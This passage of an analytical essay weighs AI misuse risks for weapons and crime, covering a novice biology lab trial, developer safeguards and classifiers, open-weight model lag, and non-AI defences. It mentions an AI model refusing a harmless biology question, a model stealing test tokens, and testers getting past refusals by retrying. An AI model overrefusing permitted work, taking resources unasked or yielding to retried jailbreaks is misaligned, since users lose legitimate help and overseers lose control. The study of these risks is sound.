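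The evidence supports some of these changes more than others. If Case Lackner and Kara are right that the information for a crude device is already public, AI may add little to the chance of making one. The Ebisawa case is a reason to doubt that AI would double a buyer's success on the black market, since AI cannot create honest sellers. An increase in the number of capable groups is perhaps the most plausible of the three changes, because AI could help with the organisation that most terrorists have lacked. But a group counts as capable in Bunn's model only if it could carry out a nuclear plot, and AI that writes good plans may produce many groups that only think they could.

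Governments could also reduce the risk by protecting the material better. In the model, they would have to cut the chance of an attacker obtaining it by about three-quarters to bring the last row back down to 29%. That would be difficult, but it would work against attackers whether or not they used AI, and whichever AI model they used.

All of these results depend on Bunn's starting figures, which may be much too high. Allison forecast in 2018 that the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack by the end of 2024 was 51% or more, having already lost bets on a similar forecast for the previous decade. He compared the forecasts to tosses of a slightly weighted coin and argued that one or two misses prove very little. Two misses in a row would happen about 24% of the time if he were right, but about 98% of the time if the true chance were 1% a decade, so the record favours the lower figure by roughly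 four to one.

The starting figure matters most for deciding how much to spend. Suppose AI helps gangs to bribe or blackmail insiders, as in the second row of the table. On Bunn's figures, the chance of an attack in ten years rises by 3.7 percentage points. At $4 trillion per attack, that adds about $150 billion to the expected damage. If each attempt has only Mueller's one-in-a-million chance of success, the same proportional increase adds less than $4 million.

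## Biological and chemical weapons compared with nuclear ones

AI cannot supply the guarded material that a nuclear explosive needs, so most people who rank misuse highly base their argument on biological weapons. Amodei worries most about these weapons because they could do so much damage and are so hard to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

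The materials are much easier to get than enriched uranium or plutonium. Universities, hospitals and companies worldwide work with microbes, and Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that some laboratory kits cost only a few hundred dollars. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reports that the American government recently imposed new rules on synthetic DNA orders to deter bioterrorism.

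A biological attack can also grow after it has begun. Suppose an attacker infects 100 people and each case leads to two more. The tenth round of infection alone would produce more than 100,000 new cases. If people stay at home and each case leads to an average of only 0.9 more, the outbreak shrinks and eventually ends. Not every biological weapon spreads this way. Anthrax, which killed five people after someone posted it to American politicians and journalists in 2001, hardly ever passes from one person to another.

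Lack of knowledge may also be a larger part of the barrier to making biological weapons than nuclear ones. In Bunn's model, a group that has nuclear material has a 40% chance of turning it into a working bomb, so perfect advice could multiply its chances by at most 2.5. If lack of knowledge were all that stopped 999 out of every 1,000 people who try to make a biological weapon (an invented figure), perfect advice could multiply the number who succeed by 1,000. How much AI could add depends on how much of the barrier is lack of knowledge, and how much of the missing knowledge a chatbot can pass on.

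Chemical weapons fall between biological and nuclear ones. Their ingredients are easier to get than nuclear material, and AI could give the same kind of scientific advice as for biological weapons, which is one reason developers often assess the two together. But a chemical does not reproduce, so to harm ten times as many people, an attacker generally has to make and distribute much more of it.

### Skill, production and delivery

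Sceptics answer that scientific knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted by Hindustan Times, says that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Experiments often fail, and it takes experience to work out why. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how learned mainly through practice. An attacker also has to produce enough of the agent, keep it effective and deliver it without being caught.

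The few attacks that have happened fit this view. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, but the biological weapons it tried before its nerve gas attack in Tokyo killed nobody. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at an American army laboratory, who had training and access that a novice would lack.

Few people want to carry out such an attack. David Manheim, who runs a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, told Transformer that the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. A contagious disease could also infect an attacker's own supporters, which might deter a group with political aims, though not someone who wants to kill everyone.

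These cases all predate chatbots. SFist reports that biosecurity experts who test AI products got several to give detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The companies replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm. Experts can tell whether advice sounds right, but they are poor judges of whether a beginner could follow it. Finding that out requires testing beginners in a laboratory.

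### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to work through tasks modelled on producing a virus. The virus used in the study is not known to cause disease.

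Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people in each group completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

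| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Later estimate for a typical task | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The lower success rate in the AI group means very little. If two more of its members had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

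Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even made success less likely. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

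The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. These results overlap, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Even so, together with the cell-growing result, they suggest that the models gave some help.

### What the result can and cannot exclude

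The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in the conditions it tested. The top of the interval for the core tasks is a 2.62-fold increase, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with good records, to predict the results. The median prediction was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, at 30% without AI and 40% with it.

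The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. The trial therefore does not prove that AI gives novices no help.

The participants' work was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. They had a well-equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they did each task separately, whereas an attacker would have to find a place to work and complete the whole project. But the participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home. An attacker could take a year, recruit others and learn to use the models better.

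The trial also tested only novices. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had a researcher working on the trial. It points out that testing whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder (METR, 2026). Some of the best evidence on experts comes from Anthropic's test of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 for written plans with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, but none of the plans was fully viable.

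### Why the models helped so little

The same generation of models looked much more useful in tests done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

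One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description. An earlier, much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also looked at beginners doing physical experiments and treated practical skill as central.

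Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models were often wrong. Beginners cannot easily tell a good answer from a plausible mistake, so confident errors may have delayed participants by weeks. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice when Rodriguez and colleagues checked them.

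If the AI group failed mainly because of poor manual skill, better chatbots will help only slowly, but if the main problem was bad advice from the models, the barrier may already be lower than it was in 2025. Both probably contributed, since the group did comparatively well at growing cells, where the models could give clear instructions, and struggled with assembling DNA, where the models made many errors.

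Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that society should not rely on would-be attackers' inexperience for protection, because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Five people in the trial completed the core tasks without AI, which supports this argument. The three researchers work for SecureBio, a non-profit that aims to prevent biological threats, as do some of those who reanalysed the trial. This gives them expertise, but also a professional interest in the danger being taken seriously.

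Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. METR recommends running one about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for an AI company, but it took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models in that time. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. They had previously been too pessimistic about how well the barrier would hold, and may now have overcorrected.

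### The developers' own judgements

In July 2025, while the trial was still running, OpenAI rated its new ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical capability. It called the rating a precaution, since it had not shown that the agent could help a novice make a weapon but could no longer rule this out. Anthropic and Google also strengthened their safeguards that year for similar reasons.

Anthropic went further in September 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 reaches its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not the one for novel weapons. An attacker copying a known weapon can rely on published science and a tested method, while developing a novel one would require research that might fail. If the research succeeded, however, the weapon could defeat existing vaccines and treatments.

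A company can give a precautionary "High" rating despite a null result in the laboratory, because the rating means only that it could not rule out the danger. It could give the same rating to a danger it considers 5% likely and one it considers 60% likely, so "High" cannot be converted into a number of extra attackers.

The companies also rate their own models. They define the thresholds, choose most of the tests and interpret the results. A company has a reason to avoid a high rating, because it would have to add safeguards that annoy customers, but a high rating also helps it promote the model as powerful. Outsiders can check little of this, partly because publishing the most realistic tests could help an attacker.

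The stronger safeguards also affect legitimate researchers. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor and four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist graded the best answers from two of the open models above the predecessor's. The test used one harmless question and one grader, so it doesn't show that open models would be equally good at helping with a weapon.

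### Guns, vehicles and explosives

Some terrorism analysts think attention to weapons of mass destruction distracts from more likely attacks. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argues that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and that AI will mostly help them carry out more of these attacks. Many attacks fail because of incompetence or poor logistics, and AI could help attackers overcome both.

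Brobst cites evidence that attackers have begun to use AI. The Islamic State has given its supporters a guide to AI tools, and some of its members have asked AI for help with bombs. Police said the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT. A Canadian school shooter allegedly used it before an attack in February 2026.

These cases are evidence that attackers have used AI, and nobody has such evidence for biological weapons, but they are poor evidence that AI made the attackers more capable. The Las Vegas bomber was a special forces soldier who might have managed without a chatbot, and he was the only person who died. Brobst also compares the San Bernardino attack of 2015, which killed 14 people, with the Paris attacks of the same year, which killed 130, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. But two people carried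 out the first attack and a much larger team carried out the second, and a chatbot that improves a plan does not provide more people willing to die carrying it out.

Drones might eventually make up for a small group's shortage of people. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects small groups to use increasingly autonomous weapons to attack from a distance. Armies need these weapons to be precise, but terrorists who attack civilians can accept many mistakes, so a free open-weight model may be good enough for them. Fishman co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, and acknowledges this commercial interest. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI will reinforce existing trends, such as attacks by individuals, but will also help governments to stop them.

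Brobst criticises AI companies for neglecting conventional weapons. They have hired specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but few in conventional ones, so he may well be right about them. But police and intelligence agencies have far more experience with guns and bombs than with engineered viruses, so society as a whole does not neglect conventional attacks in the same way.

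### The reply from expected harm

People who prioritise biological weapons can accept that conventional attacks are much more likely. They argue that one pandemic could kill more people than terrorists have killed in decades.

Parry and colleagues' survey gives rough estimates of the risk that, in 2028, a human-caused outbreak will kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the results of the trial. When forecasters imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median was 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if AI still gave no large advantage. They therefore thought a fivefold gain in the laboratory would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker would still need a motive, materials and a means of delivery.

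Suppose that AI does raise the risk by those 0.4 percentage points. If an outbreak would kill 100,000 people, that adds 400 expected deaths a year. If it would kill 10 million, that adds 40,000. Suppose also that conventional terrorists kill 8,000 people a year and that AI makes them 10% deadlier, which adds 800 deaths. (The size of the larger outbreak and the figures for terrorism are invented.) On these assumptions, biological weapons are the greater concern only if the average outbreak would kill more than 200,000 people.

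A contagious pathogen could easily pass that mark, so the reply is strong if the 0.4-point figure is roughly right. But that figure depends on an uplift that did not appear in the only large trial, and the forecasts also cover accidental laboratory leaks, which AI misuse does not cause. The forecasters also disagreed widely. Before they saw the results, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. How much weight to give such a rare and uncertain disaster is a separate question.

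Counting deaths also leaves out much of what conventional terrorists want. Fishman points out that they often calibrate their violence for political effect, and that a single assassination can change a country's course. He still lists new biological weapons among the risks greater than conventional terrorism, and asks companies to watch for both.

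## Which kinds of work reduce misuse

Each kind of work against misuse affects a different step in a crime or attack. Developers can train a model not to write to fraud victims or look for a way into a network. Banks can stop fraudulent payments, software companies can fix security flaws, and guards can protect nuclear material, whichever model the offender used. Alignment research makes AI systems carry out instructions more reliably, which may help offenders as much as anyone else.

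### Safeguards in models

One way to measure how well safeguards work is to compare models with and without them. In the UK institute's fraud study, the two models without safeguards wrote something ready to use in 22.5% of their responses. The other twelve averaged about 2.8%, an eighth of that rate, if every model gave about the same number of responses. The gap was much smaller for information that went beyond a web search, which appeared in about 7% of responses with safeguards and 10.7% without.

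On these figures, safeguards do more to stop models from doing criminals' work than to keep information from them. This helps against fraud, but a scammer can still get the messages he needs if he asks only for ones that look harmless. To catch him, the developer has to monitor his account and notice, for example, that he is courting 300 people at once. The comparison is also imperfect because the two models without safeguards were small.

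Anthropic tested its public models with their safeguards switched off and found that they could turn published security fixes into working attacks, though fewer than its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, could. The safeguards therefore block a real ability that criminals would gain by getting past them.

Anthropic's nuclear filter shows how accurate a safeguard can be. The company built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of American nuclear warheads. After a year of testing Claude models, NNSA staff gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish questions about building a weapon from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and the NNSA could not share its secrets,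 so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, which means about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. The harmful share is much smaller among real users, since almost everyone who asks about nuclear weapons is a student, a journalist or just curious. The test also had only about 80 harmless prompts, if the total was close to 300. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 44% chance of getting all 80 right.

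Suppose that the true rate of false alarms is 1%, and that one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is about building a weapon. In 100,000 nuclear conversations, the classifier would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in twelve would be real.

When Anthropic began using the classifier on part of its traffic, the classifier flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, then identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but the company does not report that the classifier has stopped a real offender. Even a perfect filter would do little to prevent a nuclear attack if, as most experts think, the main obstacle is getting nuclear material. The result is more useful as evidence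 that developers can build accurate filters when a government tells them what to look for.

Developers can also restrict who uses a model, as OpenAI does with the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. They then need to judge each customer only once, rather than every request. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners so they could look for flaws in important software, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*. Such restrictions fail if someone steals the model or misuses a partner's access, or if another developer releases an equally capable model to everybody.

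### How much time safeguards buy

Nothing a company does on its own servers affects a criminal who downloads a comparable model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once developers publish a model, they can never again monitor its users, ban them or withdraw it. Refusal training stays in the model, but anyone with the parameters can easily reverse it. When the institute tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past these refusals by trying a few more times.

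Safeguards on closed models therefore work best until open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of general ability. Its *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate for hacking, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports another, by Lyptus Research.

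| Source | What it measured | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months for the best open model, GLM-5.2 |
| AISI | Simulated attacks on whole networks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, with the newer GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| The Decoder | Hacking, in Lyptus Research's tests | 5.7 months |

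There is no clear trend in these numbers. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models for most of 2025, so open models are catching up on its tests. But Epoch AI's measure of the gap in general capabilities was only about three months in October 2025, so that gap has widened slightly since. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed models.

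AISI warns that its results do not show whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If open models do match it, and trail by the same four to seven months, they will reach that level between August and November 2026.

Even a constant gap between open and closed models limits what criminals can do, because they always have to use older models. Lyptus Research measures a model's hacking ability by how long its tasks would take a human expert. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and Lyptus estimates that open models are also 5.7 months behind the best closed ones. On this measure, a criminal limited to open models has about half the ability of someone with the best closed model.

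The delay is worth more if defenders use it. If a new ability would add $100 million a month to losses from extortion, keeping it from criminals for five months would save $500 million. If companies also use those months to fix half the flaws criminals would have exploited, they would save a further $50 million each month after that, or another $500 million over ten months.

Delay alone does much less against a catastrophe that could happen at any time. If a published model would add the same small risk of a biological attack every month for ten years, delaying its release by five months would remove only about 4% of the added risk. Most of the benefit would have to come from what governments did during those months.

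Safeguards may work against some offenders for longer than the gap suggests. The criminals in the extortion cases mostly used commercial models, though they could have downloaded an open one. Some may not know how, or may want the best model available. Those who want to run a model on a home computer have to wait longer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for this took up to a year to match the best ones. But price is unlikely to deter anyone. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

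Governments could try to lengthen the delay by restricting the release of powerful open models, but defenders use those models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A critic quoted in the article thinks the benefit to defenders is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points seem right, because defenders differ. A technology company can start using a new model during an attack, but a hospital needs someone else to have fixed its software beforehand.

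### Bank liability

The best measurements come from Britain, where payment firms have had to repay most victims of authorised push payment fraud since October 2024. In these scams, the criminal tricks the victim into making the transfer. They cost British consumers £460 million in 2023. Firms must repay up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days, unless the victim was too careless. The firm that received the money pays half. Before the rule, receiving firms generally paid nothing, so they had less reason to look for mule accounts.

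Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, compared the first year of the rule with 2023. The value of these scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from around 40,000 a month to 35,000, although it rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly because of smaller scams.

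The rule applied to all firms at once, so the evaluators could not compare firms under it with similar firms outside it. They attribute at least part of the fall to the rule, partly because fraud fell most at the firms that had the most of it before. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since firms with an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year anyway. Better evidence comes from interviews and surveys, in which firms called the rule an important reason for strengthening their checks. In its summary, the regulator (the PSR) is less careful than the evaluators and credits the policy with preventing nearly 35,000 scams.

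The true effect could also be larger than 21%. Frontier Economics thinks fraud would probably have grown without the rule, because people are making more payments online and fraudsters are getting better tools from AI. If losses would otherwise have risen by 10%, the rule and other new defences together cut them by about 28%.

| Effect of the policies | Estimated value per year |
|---|---|
| Less fraud of the kind the rule covers | £73 million gained |
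| Firms' extra costs for prevention and administration | £44 million to £56 million lost |
| **Net benefit** | **£17 million to £29 million** |
| Fall in scams that victims have yet to report, if it follows the same pattern | £18 million gained |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused it | £39 million lost |
| **Net benefit with both included** | **£4 million lost to £8 million gained** |

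Fraudsters can defeat the rule mainly by switching to transfers abroad or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which it does not cover. Nobody knows how much of the rise in international scams this shift caused. If it caused most of the rise, the policy roughly broke even financially, though it also spared some people the distress of a scam.

Repaying victims is also different from preventing fraud. Firms repaid 65% of losses, up from 54%, which matters a great deal to the victims, but the gang keeps the money either way. If the worry is that fraud will pay for something worse, only the fall in fraud counts. That fall may not last. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) reports that firms repaid £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter since the rule began. Some of this may be for old scams that victims reported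 late, but it could also mean that fraud is rising again.

Liability gives banks a reason to use other defences, such as delaying a suspicious payment. This gives the victim time to talk to a friend and the bank time to check the account receiving the money. A delay won't help if the scammer has already told the victim to expect it and ignore the bank's warnings. Delays also annoy honest customers. Frontier Economics found that stronger checks had made some payments harder, but saw little evidence of serious harm to consumers or businesses.

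### Faster software updates

Installing updates that fix security flaws stops some of the break-ins that lead to extortion. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet patched. When a software company publishes a fix, it also reveals where the flaw was. Turning that information into an attack used to take rare skills, which gave users time to install the update.

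AI is shortening that time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent fixes for the Firefox browser and 21 for Windows, and the model built eight working attacks from each set. It demonstrated its first Windows attack within 31 minutes, and the slowest took less than six hours. Companies can rarely install updates that fast, because they have to check that an update will not crash their systems, and many updates require shutting something down.

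Suppose a company takes 30 days to install an update and criminals need 20 days to develop an attack. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days. It would then have to install the update within 11 days to limit its exposure to 10.

Even people who install every update immediately are exposed between the time a fix is made public and the time it reaches them. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox fixes during this gap, for about $1,000 each. Only the software's developers can close the gap, by releasing the update as soon as they publish the fix.

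Once a software flaw is patched, attackers can't exploit it whichever model they use, so patching remains useful after open models catch up with closed ones. Patching does nothing about stolen passwords or bribed employees, and many extortion cases begin with one of these.

### DNA orders and nuclear material

Screening DNA orders can stop an attacker who knows how to make a dangerous pathogen but still needs the material. The supplier checks what was ordered and who the customer is, so screening works equally well whether the attacker learned from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. But if nine suppliers out of ten screen their orders, a determined attacker can look for the tenth, so a rule that covers all suppliers is much more useful than a voluntary standard that covers most. Screening also does not stop someone who takes a pathogen from a laboratory.

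Physical security at nuclear sites has a similar advantage but also a similar weakness, because a single insider can defeat several layers of it. Removing all the plutonium from a country avoids this problem.

Attacks are so rare that it is hard to measure how many either defence prevents. Britain could compare a month with 40,000 scam payments to one with 35,000, but no country has a monthly count of attempts to steal plutonium. Governments can still test the defences by sending suppliers suspicious trial orders or hiring people to try to get into a storage site. These tests would show what share of attackers the defences might miss, though not how many real attackers there are.

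### Alignment research and obedient systems

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment can make misuse easier. Their starting point is that a gang cannot carry out a long plan with an AI agent that keeps pursuing its own aims. Alignment techniques make a system's behaviour more predictable and more useful, and a criminal needs both. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls the danger of malicious people having powerful systems aligned to them the "bad principal problem". The principal is whoever the system works for.

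Friederich (2023) makes a stronger claim in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, arguing that AGI systems that always try to do what their operators want would give those operators enormous power, and that sooner or later someone would almost certainly use it to cause a catastrophe.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whose wishes the system serves. If a system gave weight to the interests of everyone it could affect, serving it faithfully would not mean harming outsiders, because there would be no outsiders. They still expect a conflict in practice, because people who get hold of a system can often retrain it to serve them instead. They examine several techniques:

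- **Learning from feedback.** People, or another AI model, compare a model's answers, and developers train it to give more answers like the preferred ones. The aim is a helpful, honest and harmless model. Helpfulness and honesty also make it more useful to a criminal. Training for harmlessness works against this, but a small amount of further training can undo it.
- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to something like honesty, and strengthen them. They can also weaken them, which would make the model more deceptive. This requires access to the model's internal workings, which its developers have, as does anyone who steals it or downloads an open one.
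- **Corrigibility.** A corrigible system allows people to correct or redirect it. That is reassuring if the developers have made a mistake, but it also lets a thief redirect the system.
- **Robustness.** Researchers try to keep a model's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations, including when someone is trying to trick it. This makes jailbreaks harder and gives a criminal no obvious new ability. The drawback is that if the developers gave the model the wrong aims, those will be stable too.

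Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see other ways to reduce the danger of losing control without making misuse easier. Developers could give systems limited goals, such as finishing a particular task, or build systems that follow simple rules of thumb and do not make long plans. A system could also keep the same aims when its users' wishes change. That would make it harder to redirect towards a crime, but it could become misaligned if people later had good reasons to change their minds. They also favour rules such as independent risk assessments and liability for developers, which should reduce both dangers. They don't think the conflict between preventing misuse and preventing loss of control justifies abandoning alignment research.

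Their argument is about future systems with superhuman abilities, and they expect the conflict to be less severe for current ones. The conflict probably matters little for ordinary fraud, but more for crimes that an agent carries out over days. The ransomware agent JadePuffer lost the key to its victim's data, and a more reliable agent would have been more effective at extortion.

However, AI companies would make their agents more reliable even if no one cared about safety, because customers pay for it. A donor who funds alignment research is therefore responsible only for what that research adds beyond that. The same research might also help to prevent crime, because a system that reliably follows its developer's rules will refuse a criminal's orders more consistently. *Alignment is not all you need* mentions this possibility, but only for models whose safeguards nobody can remove, which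 excludes today's open-weight models.

### Ngo's objection

Ngo would object to sorting the work into measures against misuse and measures against misalignment at all. Since either can lead an agent to do the same things, much of the technical work is the same too:

| To prevent misalignment | To prevent misuse |
|---|---|
| Monitor what the AI system does | Monitor what its users do with it |
| Detect a system that behaves well until it sees a chance to pursue other aims | Detect a system that someone has secretly trained to misbehave at a given signal |
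| Stop AI systems from sending each other hidden messages that cause harm | Stop people from sending jailbreaks |

This is a good argument for monitoring, which could have caught the OpenAI model's theft of test tokens whether or not a user had asked for it. It is a weaker argument for filters on users' requests, which would have missed that theft. After an alert, the developer can ban a user who was committing a crime, but if no user asked for the behaviour, it has to fix the model.

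Ngo's point about governments complicates the usual case against open models, which is that terrorists could use them to make bioweapons. Ngo thinks militaries have probably made most of the worst bioweapons, and they will have powerful AI whether or not models are open. If governments are the main threat, publishing models might even reduce the danger by helping everyone else build defences. So the right policy depends on who is likely to attack, even if the AI system would do the same things for any attacker.

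### Different work for crime and for weapons

Bank liability has the best evidence of any way to reduce fraud, and it works whether or not the fraudster uses AI. It leaves obvious gaps for foreign transfers and cryptocurrency. Some of the people Frontier Economics consulted also wanted online platforms and phone companies to bear more of the cost, because much of the fraud starts on their services. None of this is AI safety work, but AI developers can help by monitoring their customers' accounts, since only they can see one customer writing to hundreds of victims. They could also tell banks which accounts receive the money.

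Faster updates are the better-supported defence against extortion that starts with a software flaw. Restricting access to the best hacking models gives companies time to install these updates, and they have almost none without it. If a company never installs the update, the restrictions only delay the attack.

For nuclear weapons, the evidence favours guarding or removing the material. The case for safeguards in models is strongest for biological weapons, because the materials are easier to get and good advice could make more difference. But the novices in the laboratory trial did no better on the core tasks with unfiltered models, so filters on those models would probably have prevented little misuse by beginners. Newer models may well help beginners more, and filters still make sense alongside DNA screening. If filters and screening each independently stopped half of all attackers, a quarter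 would get past both, and screening would still stop half of those who switched to an open model.

The misuse of AI for crime or weapons is a weak reason to prioritise alignment research. The main reason to prioritise it is the danger of losing control of AI. Work on robustness and monitoring is a partial exception, because it should also help against criminals.

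## How misuse ranks against other priorities

A defence can work and still be a poor use of money, because the same money might do more good elsewhere. Comparing causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness requires knowing roughly what people already spend on each. The main causes to compare are safeguards against misuse, alignment research, and direct protection of nuclear and biological materials, with global health as a useful benchmark from outside AI.

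### Current spending and staff

Funding for AI safety is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The estimates for thirteen funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though these totals count some money twice because funders give to each other.

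On those totals, an extra $1 million was a 0.18% increase in 2025 but only a 0.05% increase in 2026. If AI safety has become no more important and no easier to make progress on, an extra dollar now does less than a third as much good as it did a year ago.

None of these totals separates alignment research from work on misuse. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new organisation called Resolution, is for alignment. The grants that clearly include work on misuse are smaller or less clearly specified. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects sharing just over $5 million, some of them on biological and computer security. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for areas including biological and computer security, but by November it had not published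 a list of them.

Developers pay for most safeguards themselves, and there are no good public figures for how much they spend or how many people they employ on them, so nobody can say how neglected this work is. By contrast, 80,000 Hours roughly estimates that 1,000 people work on alignment and control.

Governments pay for most of the protection of nuclear material. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts American spending on nuclear nonproliferation and counterterrorism at $2.37 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. About $853 million of that goes to two programmes that secure material around the world, catch smugglers and remove weapons-usable material from civilian sites. The NNSA has asked for 23% less for these programmes in 2027, partly because it still has extra money from 2026. The request would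 pay for 1,992 federal staff, but most of the agency's budget goes to warheads, so this figure is a poor guide to how many people protect material.

There is no good worldwide total for nuclear security spending. The IAEA's *Contributions* names 26 donors to its Nuclear Security Fund between 2020 and 2024, and says contributions have ranged from a few thousand euros to more than €11 million.

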